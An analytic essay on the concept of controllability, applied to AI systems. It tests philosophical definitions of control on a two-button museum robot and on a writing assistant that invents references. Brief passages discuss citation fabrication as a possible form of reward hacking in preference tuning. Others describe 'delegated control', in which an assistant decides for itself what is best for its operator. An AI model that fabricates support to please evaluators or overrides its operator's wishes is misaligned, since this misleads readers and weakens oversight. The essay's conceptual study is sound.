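# What it means for an AI system to be controllable: desires, reachable states and steerability

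## What it means to ask whether a system can be controlled

Roughly, a system is controllable when someone or something acting on it can bring it into a range of states or get a range of outputs from it. Engineers have given the word an exact mathematical definition, which they apply to systems such as aircraft and chemical plants. Philosophers came to the subject by asking what separates a wink from an eye twitch. Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, answers that an action is a movement that the mover controls. Writers on artificial intelligence often use the word but seldom define it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even long discussions of losing control of AI tend not to establish first what control is.

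An operator runs a writing assistant built on a language model, a program that produces text in reply to a written request (a prompt). The assistant writes a short or long text when she asks for one, but no prompt she has tried has stopped it from inventing references. This makes it hard to say whether she controls the assistant.

Her complaint is realistic. According to *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), five models first released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses and got every evaluated bibliographic field right in only 31.8%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) says that retrieval, which lets a model search a database, reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it at scale. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cites rates of 17 to 33% for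 commercial legal tools that query a case-law database before they answer.

A rate of this kind does not show whether the operator lacks control, though, because it is an average over the requests people happened to make, and an untried request might bring it to zero. For example, an assistant that complied with a request for no references would invent none. Not answering also matters in the biomedical comparison, where Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate over all responses but answered only about half the time. The operator presumably wants references that exist, in a text that needs them, which is a different request.

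Whether a system can be controlled also depends on who is trying to control it. The operator can vary the prompt, and the company that trained the model can vary the training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* offers a reason why changing the training might help. Preference tuning, the stage of training that favours the answers evaluators like, rewards answers that look supported, and an invented citation looks as well supported as a real one to an evaluator who does not check. If that is right, the developer could affect a fault that the operator's prompts cannot. The operator can still control what is published by looking up every reference and removing the false ones, even if the assistant keeps inventing them. Chin and colleagues make the general point that a claim of control is always relative to who has it and at what level, and that someone can lose it at a lower level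 and keep it at a higher one.

### Terms

We need a few fixed terms to keep such claims apart. The *controller* is the person, group, device or other AI system that supplies the inputs. The *controlled system* is the one whose states or outputs are at issue. A *state* is a description of that system at one moment, full enough to determine how it will respond to the next input. An *input* is anything the controller can vary to affect the system, such as a button press, a force or a prompt. An *output* is the part or measured property of the state that the controller cares about, such as the length of a text. A *target* is a state or output to bring about, whether or not anyone wants it.

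These terms are close to the ones engineers already use. Chin and colleagues quote a 1990 definition by Doyle and colleagues, in which the objective in a control system is to make some output behave in a desired way by manipulating some input. The hazard analysis in *From Silos to Systems* (2024) sorts the parts of an AI deployment, including people, into controllers and controlled processes, and examines what actions each controller can take and what it needs to observe in real time. The ISO/IEC specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) covers state observability and state transition, or roughly, whether one can tell what state the system is in and how it moves from one state to another. The word "target" is a deliberate departure from this usage, because Doyle's definition includes a desire and whether a desire belongs there is disputed.

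### Control and its neighbours

Controlling something involves causing something to happen to it, but it is possible to cause without controlling. The blog post *Control* (tsvibt, 2022) tries out several rough definitions, including that one element controls another when it makes the other do something, or when it modifies the other's state. A reader replied with the example of an avalanche that destroys a village without controlling anything. The avalanche would come down the same way if the village were not there, and if its path ran slightly to one side, it would not veer to hit the houses. The same reply gives an example with both causation and control, in which makers of slate tiles traditionally leave wet slabs out in the winter cold so that the freezing water will split them into thin sheets. The ice causes the slate to split, but the workers control the slate because they do whatever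 is necessary to get it into the form they want.

Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, distinguishes causation from control by comparing ballistic trajectories with remote control. A gunner causes the whole flight of a shell but can't change where it lands once it has left the barrel. A drone pilot can still steer during the flight, and Dennett attributes this control to feedback, which is current information about the effects of each joystick push and button press. The gunner could also choose among landing places while still aiming. Whether someone controls an outcome can therefore depend on the state things are in at the time.

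Control still depends on causal relationships. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* starts from the commonsense idea that these are the relationships people could use for manipulation and control, so if C causes E, changing C in the right way should change E. A cause that nobody can vary, such as the pull of gravity on the snow, gives nobody control.

Influence is weaker than control. In an example from tsvibt, someone sets a thermostat to 90 degrees Fahrenheit and also switches on a window air conditioner. The room still gets hot. The air conditioner barely changes the temperature, but it makes the furnace work noticeably harder, and tsvibt counts that force as one dimension of control, its "amplitude". It seems clearer to say that the air conditioner influences the temperature and that whoever sets the thermostat controls it.

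Definitions of control vary a good deal. Principia Cybernetica Web's dictionary entry *Control* gives two. Arbib defines it as choosing a system's inputs so that its state or outputs change in, or close to, some desired way. Krippendorff includes any directing influence on a system's behaviour, and adds that any one-way communication involves control of the receiver by the sender. By that definition, a weather forecaster controls everyone who takes an umbrella because of the forecast. Krippendorff's definition is too broad to help with the operator's question. If her plea for accuracy cuts the number of invented references by a tenth, she has influenced the assistant, but this doesn't show that she can bring the number to a target such as zero.

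Some social theorists would instead give up the idea of control and speak only of influence. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who hold that outsiders can only perturb a social system, not command it, and who recommend "attunement" in place of control. Chin and colleagues answer that attunement, or watching how a system operates and shaping its conditions, is already much of what they mean by control. Their answer is fair when the shaping reliably leads to a chosen result, but when it does not, Watson and Brezovec seem right not to call it control.

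A person can predict exactly what a system will do without being able to control it. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and then attain them reliably, provided that success is not a foregone conclusion. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. The reliability requirement also rules out a person who sets out to win the lottery. Control doesn't require complete prediction either, since a driver can hold a car in its lane through gusts of wind that she could not have predicted. A developer who can forecast that a model will fabricate a third of its references may be no nearer to changing that behavior.

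Alignment, in the usual sense, is a match between what an AI system does or aims at and what people want from it. The match can exist without control. If an assistant writes only short texts and its operator likes short texts, she won't notice that she can't control the length until she needs a long one. Conversely, a system can respond to every input even if its default behavior is useless. Writers on AI often conflate alignment and control. Russell (2019), as Chin and colleagues report him, frames the problem of control as the difficulty of getting highly capable systems to act reliably in accordance with human intentions, which could equally describe alignment.

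Chin and colleagues make alignment a condition of control, alongside the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to counter disturbances. They require the goals of a system's parts to fit the goals of the whole. In one of their examples, a delivery company relies on drivers who intend to arrive on time. Alignment is still distinct from control, because drivers who would follow the same route whatever the company told them might be perfectly aligned with it, yet the company would not control where they went.

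"AI control" also refers to a research programme on safeguards against models that their developers do not trust, which is a different sense of "control".

### Having control and exercising it

Harry Frankfurt describes a driver who lets his car coast downhill. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, and he never touches the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt holds that the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because he is prepared to intervene if necessary and is in a position to do so more or less effectively. Di Nucci (2013) builds on this case in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* and concludes that one can be in control of a thing without actively controlling it.

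Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, distinguishes exercising control from possessing it. As a first approximation, he says that an agent exercises control by bringing its behaviour to match the content of an intention, through the right sort of causal route. An agent possesses control if it can do this repeatedly and in varied circumstances. In his example, a batter named Frankie, who has never hit a home run, shuts his eyes, intends to hit one, swings wildly and succeeds. Frankie's behaviour matches his intention, but the home run is not an exercise of control, and he doesn't possess much control either. To measure how much he possesses, Shepherd would vary the case, for instance by making the ball an inch higher or a mile an hour faster, and count how often Frankie hit another home run.

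The count gives possession a number: the rate of success over a large and well-chosen set of circumstances in which the agent has the intention and tries to carry it out. A darts player in Shepherd's paper aims at the bullseye in 100 circumstances. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His degree of control is then 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on how close a throw has to be to count. Kelley's account has a place for the same thought, since one of the three conditions that she sets on control is modal, which is to say that it concerns what would or could happen. (The other two concern the mover's aim and the explanation of the movement.)

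Controllability is an ability the operator has, whether or not she uses it. If the assistant is controllable in length, she could get a short text or a long one, even on a day when she asks for neither. A log of past outputs is therefore weaker evidence of controllability than it looks, because it only records what happened under the inputs somebody chose, and controllability also depends on what would happen under other inputs.

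### A robot with two buttons

We can test the definitions on an invented example small enough to follow by hand. A robot is in a museum with five rooms. Its remote control has two buttons, left and right, and each press either moves the robot to another room or leaves it where it is.

| Robot is in | Left button | Right button |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | goes to Gallery | goes to Shop |
| Gallery | goes to Hall | goes to Archive |
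| Shop | goes to Hall | stays in Shop |
| Archive | stays in Archive | stays in Archive |
| Cellar | goes to Hall | stays in Cellar |

The state is the room the robot is in, because that room and the button pressed determine where the robot goes next. The inputs are the two buttons, the output is also the room, and a target might be "in the Shop". The controller is whoever or whatever presses the buttons. In the Archive, neither button has any effect. The left button takes the robot out of the Cellar, but neither button takes it there from another room.

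The table fully describes how the robot works, but people who agree on every line of it could still disagree about whether the robot is controllable, because definitions of control differ on four questions.

Dennett's definition requires that the controller can drive the system into whichever state the controller wants, as long as that state is within the system's normal range. This raises the question of whose wants count. A curator and a visitor may want the robot in different rooms, and a timer wired to the robot's buttons wants nothing, although it can move the robot about as well as a person pressing them.

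Whether a system is controllable also depends on which states count. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) describes controllability in control theory as the capability to move a system around its entire configuration space, and adds that no signal can bring a system to some states. Control theorists therefore work out which states inputs can reach from a given start. One might count the robot's inability to reach the Cellar against its controllability, or one might say that the room doesn't matter because the museum never needs the robot there.

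Does a suitable input only have to exist, or must the controller also know which input it is? Someone who cannot see which room the robot is in may have the right button in front of her without knowing it is the right one. Similarly, a prompt that would stop the writing assistant from inventing references might exist among the vast number nobody has tried, without the operator knowing which it is.

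Whether a system can be controlled also depends on what the environment may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* follows William Alston in separating what a person can do directly, such as imagining a pink elephant, from what takes some cooperation from the world, such as opening a door or turning on a light. The table is correct only if the world cooperates. If a guard may lock the door between the Hall and the Shop, or a visitor may push the robot into the next room, a press that the table lists as sufficient may fail. A definition therefore has to specify whether control means reaching the target when nothing interferes or reaching it whatever the guard and the visitor do.

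## Control as getting a system into any state one wants

In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, Daniel Dennett proposed that A controls B if and only if A can drive B into whichever state A wants within B's "normal range". He adds that if B is capable of being in some state and A wants it there but has no way of getting it there, then A's desire is frustrated and "to that extent" A does not control B. Gentry (2020) quotes the definition in full in *Extended Control Systems*.

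Each of the definition's main expressions ("can drive", "wants", "whichever" and "normal range") excludes something. Two people who accept the definition can still disagree about control because they read one of these expressions differently.

### "Can drive"

"Can" makes control an ability, so a curator controls the museum robot even while the remote is in her pocket. "Drive" requires her inputs to bring about the result. If the floor slopes and the robot rolls into the Shop by itself, she has not driven it there, even if she wanted it to go there. One lucky press doesn't show that she can drive it anywhere either.

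Dennett's sentence needs to mention time, but doesn't. Suppose the robot is in the Hall. The curator can send it to the Gallery, the Shop or the Archive, or leave it where it is. But if she chooses the Archive, she can't get it out again, so she loses control of the robot with that last press. Dennett's 2019 lecture allows for this with its example of a gunner, who can't redirect a shell in flight, just as the curator can't redirect the robot once it is in the Archive.

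The 2019 account ties control to feedback, so if we treat it as a definition, it is stricter than the 1984 one. A curator who knows that the robot is in the Hall can close her eyes and send it to the Archive by pressing left, then right. She gets no feedback, but it would be odd to deny that she controls where it goes. However, if the robot had been in the Gallery, the same two presses would have taken it through the Hall to the Shop without her noticing. Feedback is probably best understood as the usual source of the ability that the 1984 definition describes. Controllers need it when they are unsure of the starting state or when something may interfere.

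The 1984 definition also considers each state separately. From the Hall, the curator can send the robot to the Archive or to the Shop, but she can't send it to the Archive today and the Shop tomorrow. If control should last after it is used, the definition needs a further condition that after reaching any state in the range, A can still reach all the others. The curator has lasting control over the Hall, the Gallery and the Shop, but not over a range that also includes the Archive, because she can't send the robot from there to the Shop.

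### "Wants"

A toddler who bangs on the buttons doesn't control the robot, because where it goes has nothing to do with where the toddler wants it. This is true even though the banging may send the robot through four rooms in a minute, more than the curator does in a week. Dennett allows that the wants need not be human states, and Gentry prefers to speak of goals, which allows for devices such as thermostats.

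In Dennett's definition, A can also be a group. Suppose the robot is in the Hall, the curator has the left button and a guard has the right one. The curator alone can send the robot to the Gallery and back. The guard alone can send it to the Shop but can't bring it back. Together they can also reach the Archive, so the pair has some control that neither member has. The definition applies to the pair as long as they agree on a room. If the curator wants the robot in the Gallery and the guard wants it in the Shop, there is no room that the pair wants, and we can't apply the definition without an account of what it means for a pair to want something.

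### Actual and possible wants

Suppose a spectator always wants the weather to be exactly as it is. If "whichever" covers only the states she actually wants, she seems to control the weather, because she always gets the weather she wants.

The curator doesn't drive the weather into any state, but the same problem arises with a system she does drive. Suppose the remote control breaks, so that both buttons send the robot to the Archive from any room, and suppose she wants it there. She drives the robot to the Archive and gets everything she wants, but she has no say in where it goes, because she could only have sent it to the Archive, whatever she wanted.

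Counting only actual wants has two more odd results. If we ignore "drive", a person with no wants about the robot controls it, because there is no state she wants and can't bring about. And a curator whose robot is stuck in the Archive could regain control by ceasing to want it anywhere else, which may be sensible but leaves the robot stuck.

Dennett's wording supports both readings. The rider refers to a state that A wants, which suggests actual wants, but "whichever" normally offers a choice. A host who tells a guest to take whichever seat he wants is offering every free seat, including the ones the guest would never pick. Dennett's later remarks favour reading the rider as offering a choice. In an interview with Tufts Now (2020), he borrows the engineers' notion of a degree of freedom, such as one joint of a robot's arm, and calls it "an opportunity for control". An engineer counts the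 joint whether or not anyone wants to bend it. In the 2019 lecture, Dennett also endorses Sam Harris's remark that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings, but he takes loving one's strings to involve protecting them from people who would turn one into a puppet, which requires more than being content.

At the other extreme, "whichever" could cover every want that A might have, and then almost nobody would control anything. A driver might want her car to be across the river this instant. The normal range excludes that, but it still includes countless states that she could want and couldn't bring about, because a state is a full description of the car, down to the temperature of each spark plug. So "states" in Dennett's definition has to mean something coarser, such as the car's speed and direction, which are outputs.

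Several readings lie between these extremes, and a small fault shows how they differ. Suppose the door between the Hall and the Shop jams, so the robot can no longer get into the Shop, but the curator doesn't want it there today anyway.

We might count all the wants she has over some period, such as a week. She then lacks control if she will want the robot in the Shop on Friday, and has it otherwise. One problem is that whether she has control on Monday depends on what she wants on Friday. Another is that a person who never wants much easily counts as having control.

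Another possibility is to count the wants that a person could easily have had. The contented spectator then no longer counts as having control if she could easily have wanted sunshine, because she wouldn't have got it. But this makes control depend on temperament. Suppose a guard and a curator have the same remote control, which can't send the robot to the Shop. The incurious guard, who would never want to send it there, controls the robot, while the restless curator does not. That difference might be acceptable in a claim about the guard, but it is strange in a claim about whether the robot is controllable.

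Or we could count the wants that someone in the curator's position has reason to have. If her job includes sending the robot to the Shop at closing time, the jammed door reduces her control whether or not she cares. Organisations often seem to think of control this way. But somebody has to write the job description, and leaving out a task the robot can't do would be enough for her to count as having control.

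Finally, we could count every state in the normal range, whether or not the controller would want it. On this free-choice reading, the jammed door reduces the control of anyone who holds the remote. This seems the best reading for claims about systems, because nobody can gain control by wanting less. Its drawback is that the normal range alone determines which states matter.

The free-choice reading also has to specify what makes a state available. Suppose the door works again, but a guard is watching the curator's face and will cut the robot's power if she looks as though she wants it in the Shop. Today she wants it in the Gallery, so the guard does nothing. One button would take the robot to the Shop, but if she wanted it there, she would fail. Dennett's definition is about getting what one wants, so under it the Shop is presumably unavailable to her, though it would be available under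 a definition based only on the buttons.

### Who fixes the normal range?

Some restriction is necessary, because being in pieces is also a possible state of the robot, and the curator doesn't lack control just because she can't put it in that state with two buttons.

The range of states might come from the design. If the maker meant the robot to spend its nights in the Cellar, the Cellar is in the range, and the curator lacks some control because no button takes the robot there. This works for machines whose makers decided in advance which states they should be in, but less well for the writing assistant, since nobody listed the texts it was supposed to produce.

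A statistical definition would instead count a state as normal if the system is often in it. If porters carry the robot down to the Cellar every evening, the Cellar is normal. But where the robot has been depends on what people did with it. If the door to the Shop has been jammed for years, the Shop drops out of the normal range, and the jam no longer counts against anyone's control.

Whether a result is statistically normal also depends on how many responses we consider together. The 2026 models in the biomedical comparison fabricated about 35% of their responses, so a response without fabrication is well within the normal range. But if each response carried that risk independently, ten clean responses in a row would occur only about 1.3% of the time. An operator who needs ten clean responses may therefore be asking for something abnormal, even though each response would be normal on its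 own.

Shepherd's account of control, as Gentry quotes it, also uses the phrase "normal range", but for the behaviour of the agent who exercises control. He defines that range using varied circumstances, of the same kind in which he would test Frankie the batter. We could use this method for the controlled system too. The range would then include the Shop again, because the robot would go there in circumstances where the door opened. This works better than relying on the record, but someone still has to choose the circumstances, and it isn't obvious whether to include ones in which a porter carries the robot downstairs.

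Perhaps the range depends on the interests of the speaker. A museum director who never needs the robot in the Cellar can say that the curator controls it completely. An insurer who wants it down there before a storm can say that the curator doesn't. These claims are compatible because they concern different ranges. This view seems closest to how people talk, but it is easy to abuse. A company could claim to control its assistant "within the normal range" after excluding every output it had failed to get. To prevent this, a speaker should state the range before finding out what the controller can do.

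Dennett's definition also doesn't match his rider, because the definition covers only B's normal range of states, while the rider covers any state that B is capable of being in and that A wants. Suppose the robot is capable of being in the Cellar, but the Cellar is outside its normal range. A curator who wants the robot there and can't get it there may still control it by the definition, but by the rider she lacks some control. We could make the two agree by counting every state that B is capable of as normal, but then being in pieces would count as a normal state for the robot. It seems better to use the definition to decide whether A controls B at all, and the rider to measure how far A falls short of complete control.

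### One desired region or a choice among many

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) gives a definition of control that sounds much like Dennett's. System A has control over system B if A can influence B to achieve A's desired subset of state space. The state space is the set of all possible states, and the desired subset is the set of states that would satisfy A.

The two definitions differ in how much A must be able to do. Let *R* be the set of states that A can drive B into from B's present state, *N* the normal range and *D* the desired subset. On the free-choice reading, Dennett requires that A can drive B into every state in *N* (*N* ⊆ *R*). Brcic and Yampolskiy require only that A can drive B into at least one state in *D* (*R* ∩ *D* ≠ ∅). If A wants some state in the normal range, control in Dennett's sense implies control in theirs, but not the reverse.

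The curator with the broken remote can send the robot only to the Archive, which is where she wants it. She has control by Brcic and Yampolskiy's definition but not by Dennett's, because she couldn't have sent the robot to the Hall or the Shop. Suppose instead that her remote works and the robot is in the Hall, but the only place she wants it is the Cellar, which is outside the normal range. She then has control by Dennett's definition but not by Brcic and Yampolskiy's.

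Brcic and Yampolskiy's definition suits people who mainly want to know whether a dangerous system can be kept within acceptable limits. The operator of a chemical plant, for example, needs to get it into a safe condition and may not care which one. But the definition makes control easier for people who accept more states, since a larger *D* is easier to reach. It also doesn't account for changes of mind. If the curator with the broken remote decides tomorrow that the robot should be in the Hall, she won't be able to put it there, although neither the robot nor the remote has changed. Chin and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that a controller be able to reset its goals.

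Brcic and Yampolskiy also use "state" to mean the condition of the universe. Taken literally, this makes control over the robot depend on things that have little to do with it. If the curator wants more visitors and the robot doesn't attract any, she lacks control over the robot even though she can send it to every room. It is more natural to say that she controls the robot but can't use it to control attendance. They remark that we usually aim at output controllability, the ability to control a system's output, which suggests a narrower definition where *D* contains only outputs of B.

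They also allow for different kinds of desire, and list four types of control that Yampolskiy had distinguished earlier. Under explicit control, an agent follows a request literally. A writing assistant asked for a text with no false references might leave out all references. Under implicit control, it uses common sense to adjust the request slightly, so it might omit only the doubtful references. Under aligned control, it tries to infer what the operator intended, which might be a text whose claims a reader can check. Under delegated control, it decides for itself what would be best for the operator in the long term, and it might conclude that she should write the text herself.

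Delegated control is hard to reconcile with Dennett's definition. The operator can't get whichever text she wants, because the assistant picks the target. Brcic and Yampolskiy can still call this control, but only by broadening "desired" to include what would be good for her.

Control differs from safety under both definitions. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that people often make unsafe choices themselves. They define safety for A as not leaving A's desired subset, and a catastrophic outcome as any state from which A can't return to it. If the curator wants the robot in the Hall, the Gallery or the Shop, then the Archive, one press from the Gallery, is a catastrophic outcome. But if the Archive is in the normal range, Dennett's definition requires her to be able to send the robot there, so complete control in his sense can include the ability to put the robot in a state where she permanently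 loses control of it.

### Degrees of control

Dennett's phrase "to that extent" implies that control comes in degrees, and the simplest measure is the number of states A can get the system into. From the Hall, the curator can get the robot into four of the five rooms, or all four if we don't count the Cellar. From the Archive, she can get it into only one.

Counting reachable states isn't always enough to tell who has more control, though. When the curator and the guard have one button each, the curator can have the robot in the Hall, where it starts, or the Gallery, and the guard can have it in the Hall or the Shop. Each can reach two states, but they are not the same two. We could give more weight to important rooms, but then we would have to decide whom they are important to. A more cautious rule is that one person has more control than another if she can reach every state the other can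 and at least one more. This rule doesn't rank the curator and the guard, which may be the right result.

Control can also be measured by the share of a system's degrees of freedom that someone controls, which can differ greatly from the share of states she can reach. Dennett tells Tufts Now that each degree of freedom in a robot's arm has to be controlled. Suppose an arm has five joints and each can be in ten positions, which makes 100,000 possible arrangements. Someone who can move three of the joints controls 60% of the degrees of freedom, but with the other two fixed, she can reach only 1,000 arrangements, or 1% of the total.

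We can extend Brcic and Yampolskiy's definition by asking two questions. The first is how small the desired region can be before A can no longer reach it. An operator who can get a text of between 480 and 520 words has more control over length than one who can only get between 300 and 700. The second is how much A's influence raises the chance of ending up in the desired region. If Saturday has a 70% chance of being dry whatever the contented spectator does, her influence does not raise that chance, even though most weeks she gets the dry Saturday she wants.

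None of these measures accounts for how well the controllers understand the system. Ratnam, in *Autonomy, Freedom and Control*, an essay based on Dennett's lecture, says that one's capacity to control a system depends both on the ways one can affect it and on how well one can model and predict it. A curator who has studied the robot's table of moves may therefore have more control than a visitor with the same buttons. The measures also leave out changes in circumstances. tsvibt uses "world-robustness" for control that holds in many possible worlds. Two curators might both be able to send their robots to four rooms today, but if one curator's remote would fail in cold weather, that curator has less control in this sense, even while the remote still works.

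## Control, ability and luck

Suppose the operator asks the writing assistant for a 500-word report and gets one. She may be able to get one whenever she wants, or she may have been lucky this time. Dennett's definition requires that a controller can drive the system into the states she wants, so whether she controls the assistant depends partly on what "can" means.

### What she would do if she tried

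The best-known answer is the conditional analysis of ability, which Hume suggests, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Abilities*. In its standard form, a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Other versions replace trying with wanting or choosing. The curator can send the robot from the Hall to the Shop because it would go there if she tried to send it. The analysis explains, without using the word "can", how she has an ability even when she isn't using it.

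Keith Lehrer's counterexample is a man with a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. Someone offers him a bowl of them. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose to, so he is unable to take one. The conditional is true even though he lacks the ability. Similarly, a man in a coma can't take a walk, but he would succeed if he tried, since he would have to be awake to try.

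Other cases suggest that a person can have an ability when the conditional is false. If a good golfer tries to make an easy putt and misses, it isn't true that he would have made it if he had tried, but he presumably had the ability. A defender of the analysis can reply that "ability" has two senses. A trained tennis player miles from any court has the general ability to serve, but lacks the specific ability to serve now, which requires a racket and a ball. The golfer had the general ability to make such putts but lacked the specific ability to make this one. This is a fair reply about the golfer, but it doesn't resolve the case of the sweets.

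Luck causes a different problem for the conditional analysis, which holds that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. Anthony Kenny describes a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in his life and can't repeat it. Philosophers usually test this kind of conditional by considering the situation most like the actual one in which the person tries. The player did try, so that is the actual situation, in which he hit the bullseye. The analysis therefore implies that he could hit it on that throw, but Kenny holds that he never had the ability.

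Kenny also points out that, on request, he can pick a card that is either red or black, but he can't pick a card of whichever color is requested. An operator is in the same position if her assistant chooses at random between a formal tone and a chatty one. She can get a report in one tone or the other, but she can't get a formal report on demand.

### Trying something else

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, keep the conditional but change what the person tries to do. In their analysis, S can do X if and only if some action is practically available to S such that, if S tried to do it, S would do X. That action may be different from X. For example, a healthy man might breathe oddly if he tried to breathe normally for the next five minutes. He can still do it, because he could work on a paper instead and would then breathe normally without thinking about it. Similarly,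 when a freak gust blows a skilled golfer's ball off course, the golfer could still have made the shot if aiming to the right of a certain tree would have worked.

The phrase "practically available" is meant to handle the case of Lehrer's phobic man. Roughly, an action is available to someone who could reasonably decide on it as a way of reaching or avoiding the goal. Whether she could depends partly on what she knows about the action's effects. The phobic man couldn't reasonably decide to take a sweet, so taking one isn't available to him, and he can't do it.

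This comes close to assuming what it was supposed to explain. Mandelkern and colleagues acknowledge that a person's abilities may affect which actions it is reasonable for her to choose, but reply that they want to clarify the meaning of "can", not reduce it to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the theory is incomplete until it explains why taking a sweet is available to most people and not to Lehrer's man. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle 2023) argues that the new analysis doesn't escape Lehrer's objection. Mandelkern and colleagues' reply seems to explain when people say "can" better than it explains what ability is.

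For general abilities, Mandelkern and colleagues require that the person could do the thing in a suitable proportion of normal situations. That proportion depends on the task. The basketball player Stephen Curry might count as able to make a very difficult kind of shot even if he makes only half of his attempts.

### Whether a lucky success shows ability

People's judgements about lucky successes conflict. In *Abilities and Success*, Boylan (2019) imagines a terrible darts player who hits the bullseye by luck and then argues that, because he hit it on that throw, he was able to hit it on that throw. The player's argument is hard to dispute.

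In *Chance, Ability, and Control*, Mandelkern (2024) goes further and argues that specific abilities don't require control, although he had described a claim of ability as a kind of guarantee in the earlier joint paper. In his example, a small child named Susie hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. If someone asks for the chance that she will be able to hit it at 3 pm, the natural answer is 0.1%. If ability required control, the answer should be zero, because everyone is sure that she has no real control over where the dart lands. The 0.1% also differs from the chance that she will hit the bullseye. If it is only 50% likely that she will throw at all, the chance of a hit falls to 0.05%, while the chance that she can hit it stays at 0.1%.

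This is a good argument about the word "able", and it suggests that ability in this sense is too weak to define control. Mandelkern doesn't claim that Susie controls the dart. If he is right, the operator was able to get today's report simply because she tried and got it, and we still don't know whether she controls the assistant.

### Shepherd's account

Shepherd starts with control instead of ability. The success rate he uses for his darts player measures how much control someone possesses, so he needs a separate account of what it is to exercise control on a particular occasion.

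He takes the content of an intention to be a plan, which can include how to do something as well as the result. For example, a basketball player named Becky intends to make a shot without the ball touching the rim or the backboard, but it hits both and drops in. Her behaviour only approximates her plan, and other things being equal, a closer match means more control.

A match between intention and outcome isn't enough for control, however. In a case that Shepherd takes from Alfred Mele, a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks the glass over. His intention caused the glass to fall, but he didn't control his hand. Philosophers call it *deviant causation* when an intention brings about the intended result in the wrong way. The deviation can also come after the person acts, as when a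 man trying to kill his enemy shoots and misses, but the noise frightens a herd of pigs, which trample the enemy to death.

One could add that control requires a route that isn't deviant. But if "not deviant" just means "controlled", the definition is circular. Shepherd avoids this by defining the right sort of route in terms of what usually happens when the agent succeeds. In his final account, an agent exercises control to a given degree, on a given occasion, if and only if three conditions hold:

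1. Her behaviour approximates the content of her intention to at least that degree.
2. Her behaviour is within her normal range, which depends on how she would behave across a sufficiently large and well-selected set of counterfactual circumstances, with the present occasion among them.
3. The causal route that produces her behaviour is one of those normally responsible for her successes at that degree across the set.

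"Normal" here means statistically usual. If the philosopher set out to knock over a glass in a hundred slightly different situations, he would usually do it by reaching out and pushing, so the shaking hand fails the third condition. Frankie's home run fails the second, because he would hardly ever hit another. An operator who asks for a 500-word report might get one because the assistant started on 3,000 words and the connection happened to fail after 500, but that isn't how she would normally get one.

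Success can also depend on chance. A basketball player who makes half his free throws may make one and miss the next even though nothing relevant differs in how he throws. Shepherd attributes the difference to noise and says that the player exercised no more control when the ball went in. This seems right, though it might seem odd that an operator who fails only by chance exercised as much control as when she succeeded.

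### Two operators

Ada and Ben each ask the assistant for a 500-word report today, and each gets one. We imagine 100 slightly varied requests from each of them, with different subjects and wordings, and count a report as a success if it has 480 to 520 words. Ada succeeds 95 times and Ben 12 times.

Both operators could get today's report according to the simple conditional analysis, since both tried and succeeded. The analysis of Mandelkern and colleagues gives the same result, because each operator sent a prompt that worked, and they say that what a person actually did almost always counts as practically available afterwards. Ada also has the general ability to get 500-word reports, but Ben doesn't, unless the task is so hard that 12 successes in 100 is good. Mandelkern's later argument implies that someone who knew their success rates this morning should have given Ada a 95% chance of being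 able to get her report and Ben a 12% chance, though both turned out to be able to.

By Shepherd's account, Ada possesses control to degree 0.95 and Ben to degree 0.12. Shepherd would compare them by their shared goal, since their intentions may strictly differ because Ada has a more detailed plan for getting the right length. Ada also exercised control today, provided the report came about in the usual way. Ben probably didn't, because a result he gets 12 times in 100 is hardly within his normal range. But if 85 in 100 of his reports have between 300 and 700 words, he may have exercised control over getting a fairly short report, and it was luck that it had 500 words.

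These verdicts depend on which 100 requests are counted. Suppose 90 of them were for reports in English and 10 were for reports in French, and Ben gives the assistant precise instructions only in French.

| Requests | Ada's successes | Ben's successes |
|---|---|---|
| 90 in English | 90 | 3 |
| 10 in French | 5 | 9 |
| All 100 | 95 | 12 |

Ben succeeds on 90% of the French requests and Ada on 50%. (Ten requests are too few for a reliable rate, but we can suppose that the same rates would hold over a thousand.) If both of today's reports were in French, then Ben's request today belongs both to the full set of 100 requests and to the French ones. His success looks like luck compared with the full set and like an exercise of control compared with the French requests, although what happened today is the same in both comparisons.

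Shepherd expects this and describes several useful ways to choose the set. For narrow control, we keep the surroundings fixed and vary only the agent, for instance how tired or attentive she is. For wide control, we also vary the surroundings, here including the language and subject of the report. He also separates "hot" circumstances, which include motives that interfere with the intention, from "cold" ones, which don't. In one of his examples, a basketball player who makes 91% of his free throws has missed several recently, and he misses again when the game depends on it. Ada might similarly succeed 95 times on quiet days and 60 times when a deadline tempts her to send the first prompt she thinks of.

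These sets all include only circumstances in which the agent tries. Lehrer's man would therefore have a perfect success rate at taking red sweets, if we could find circumstances in which he tried. So Shepherd's account doesn't solve Lehrer's problem either. This matters less for whether a system is controllable than for what the man can do, because an assistant may respond perfectly well to a prompt that its operator can't bring herself to type.

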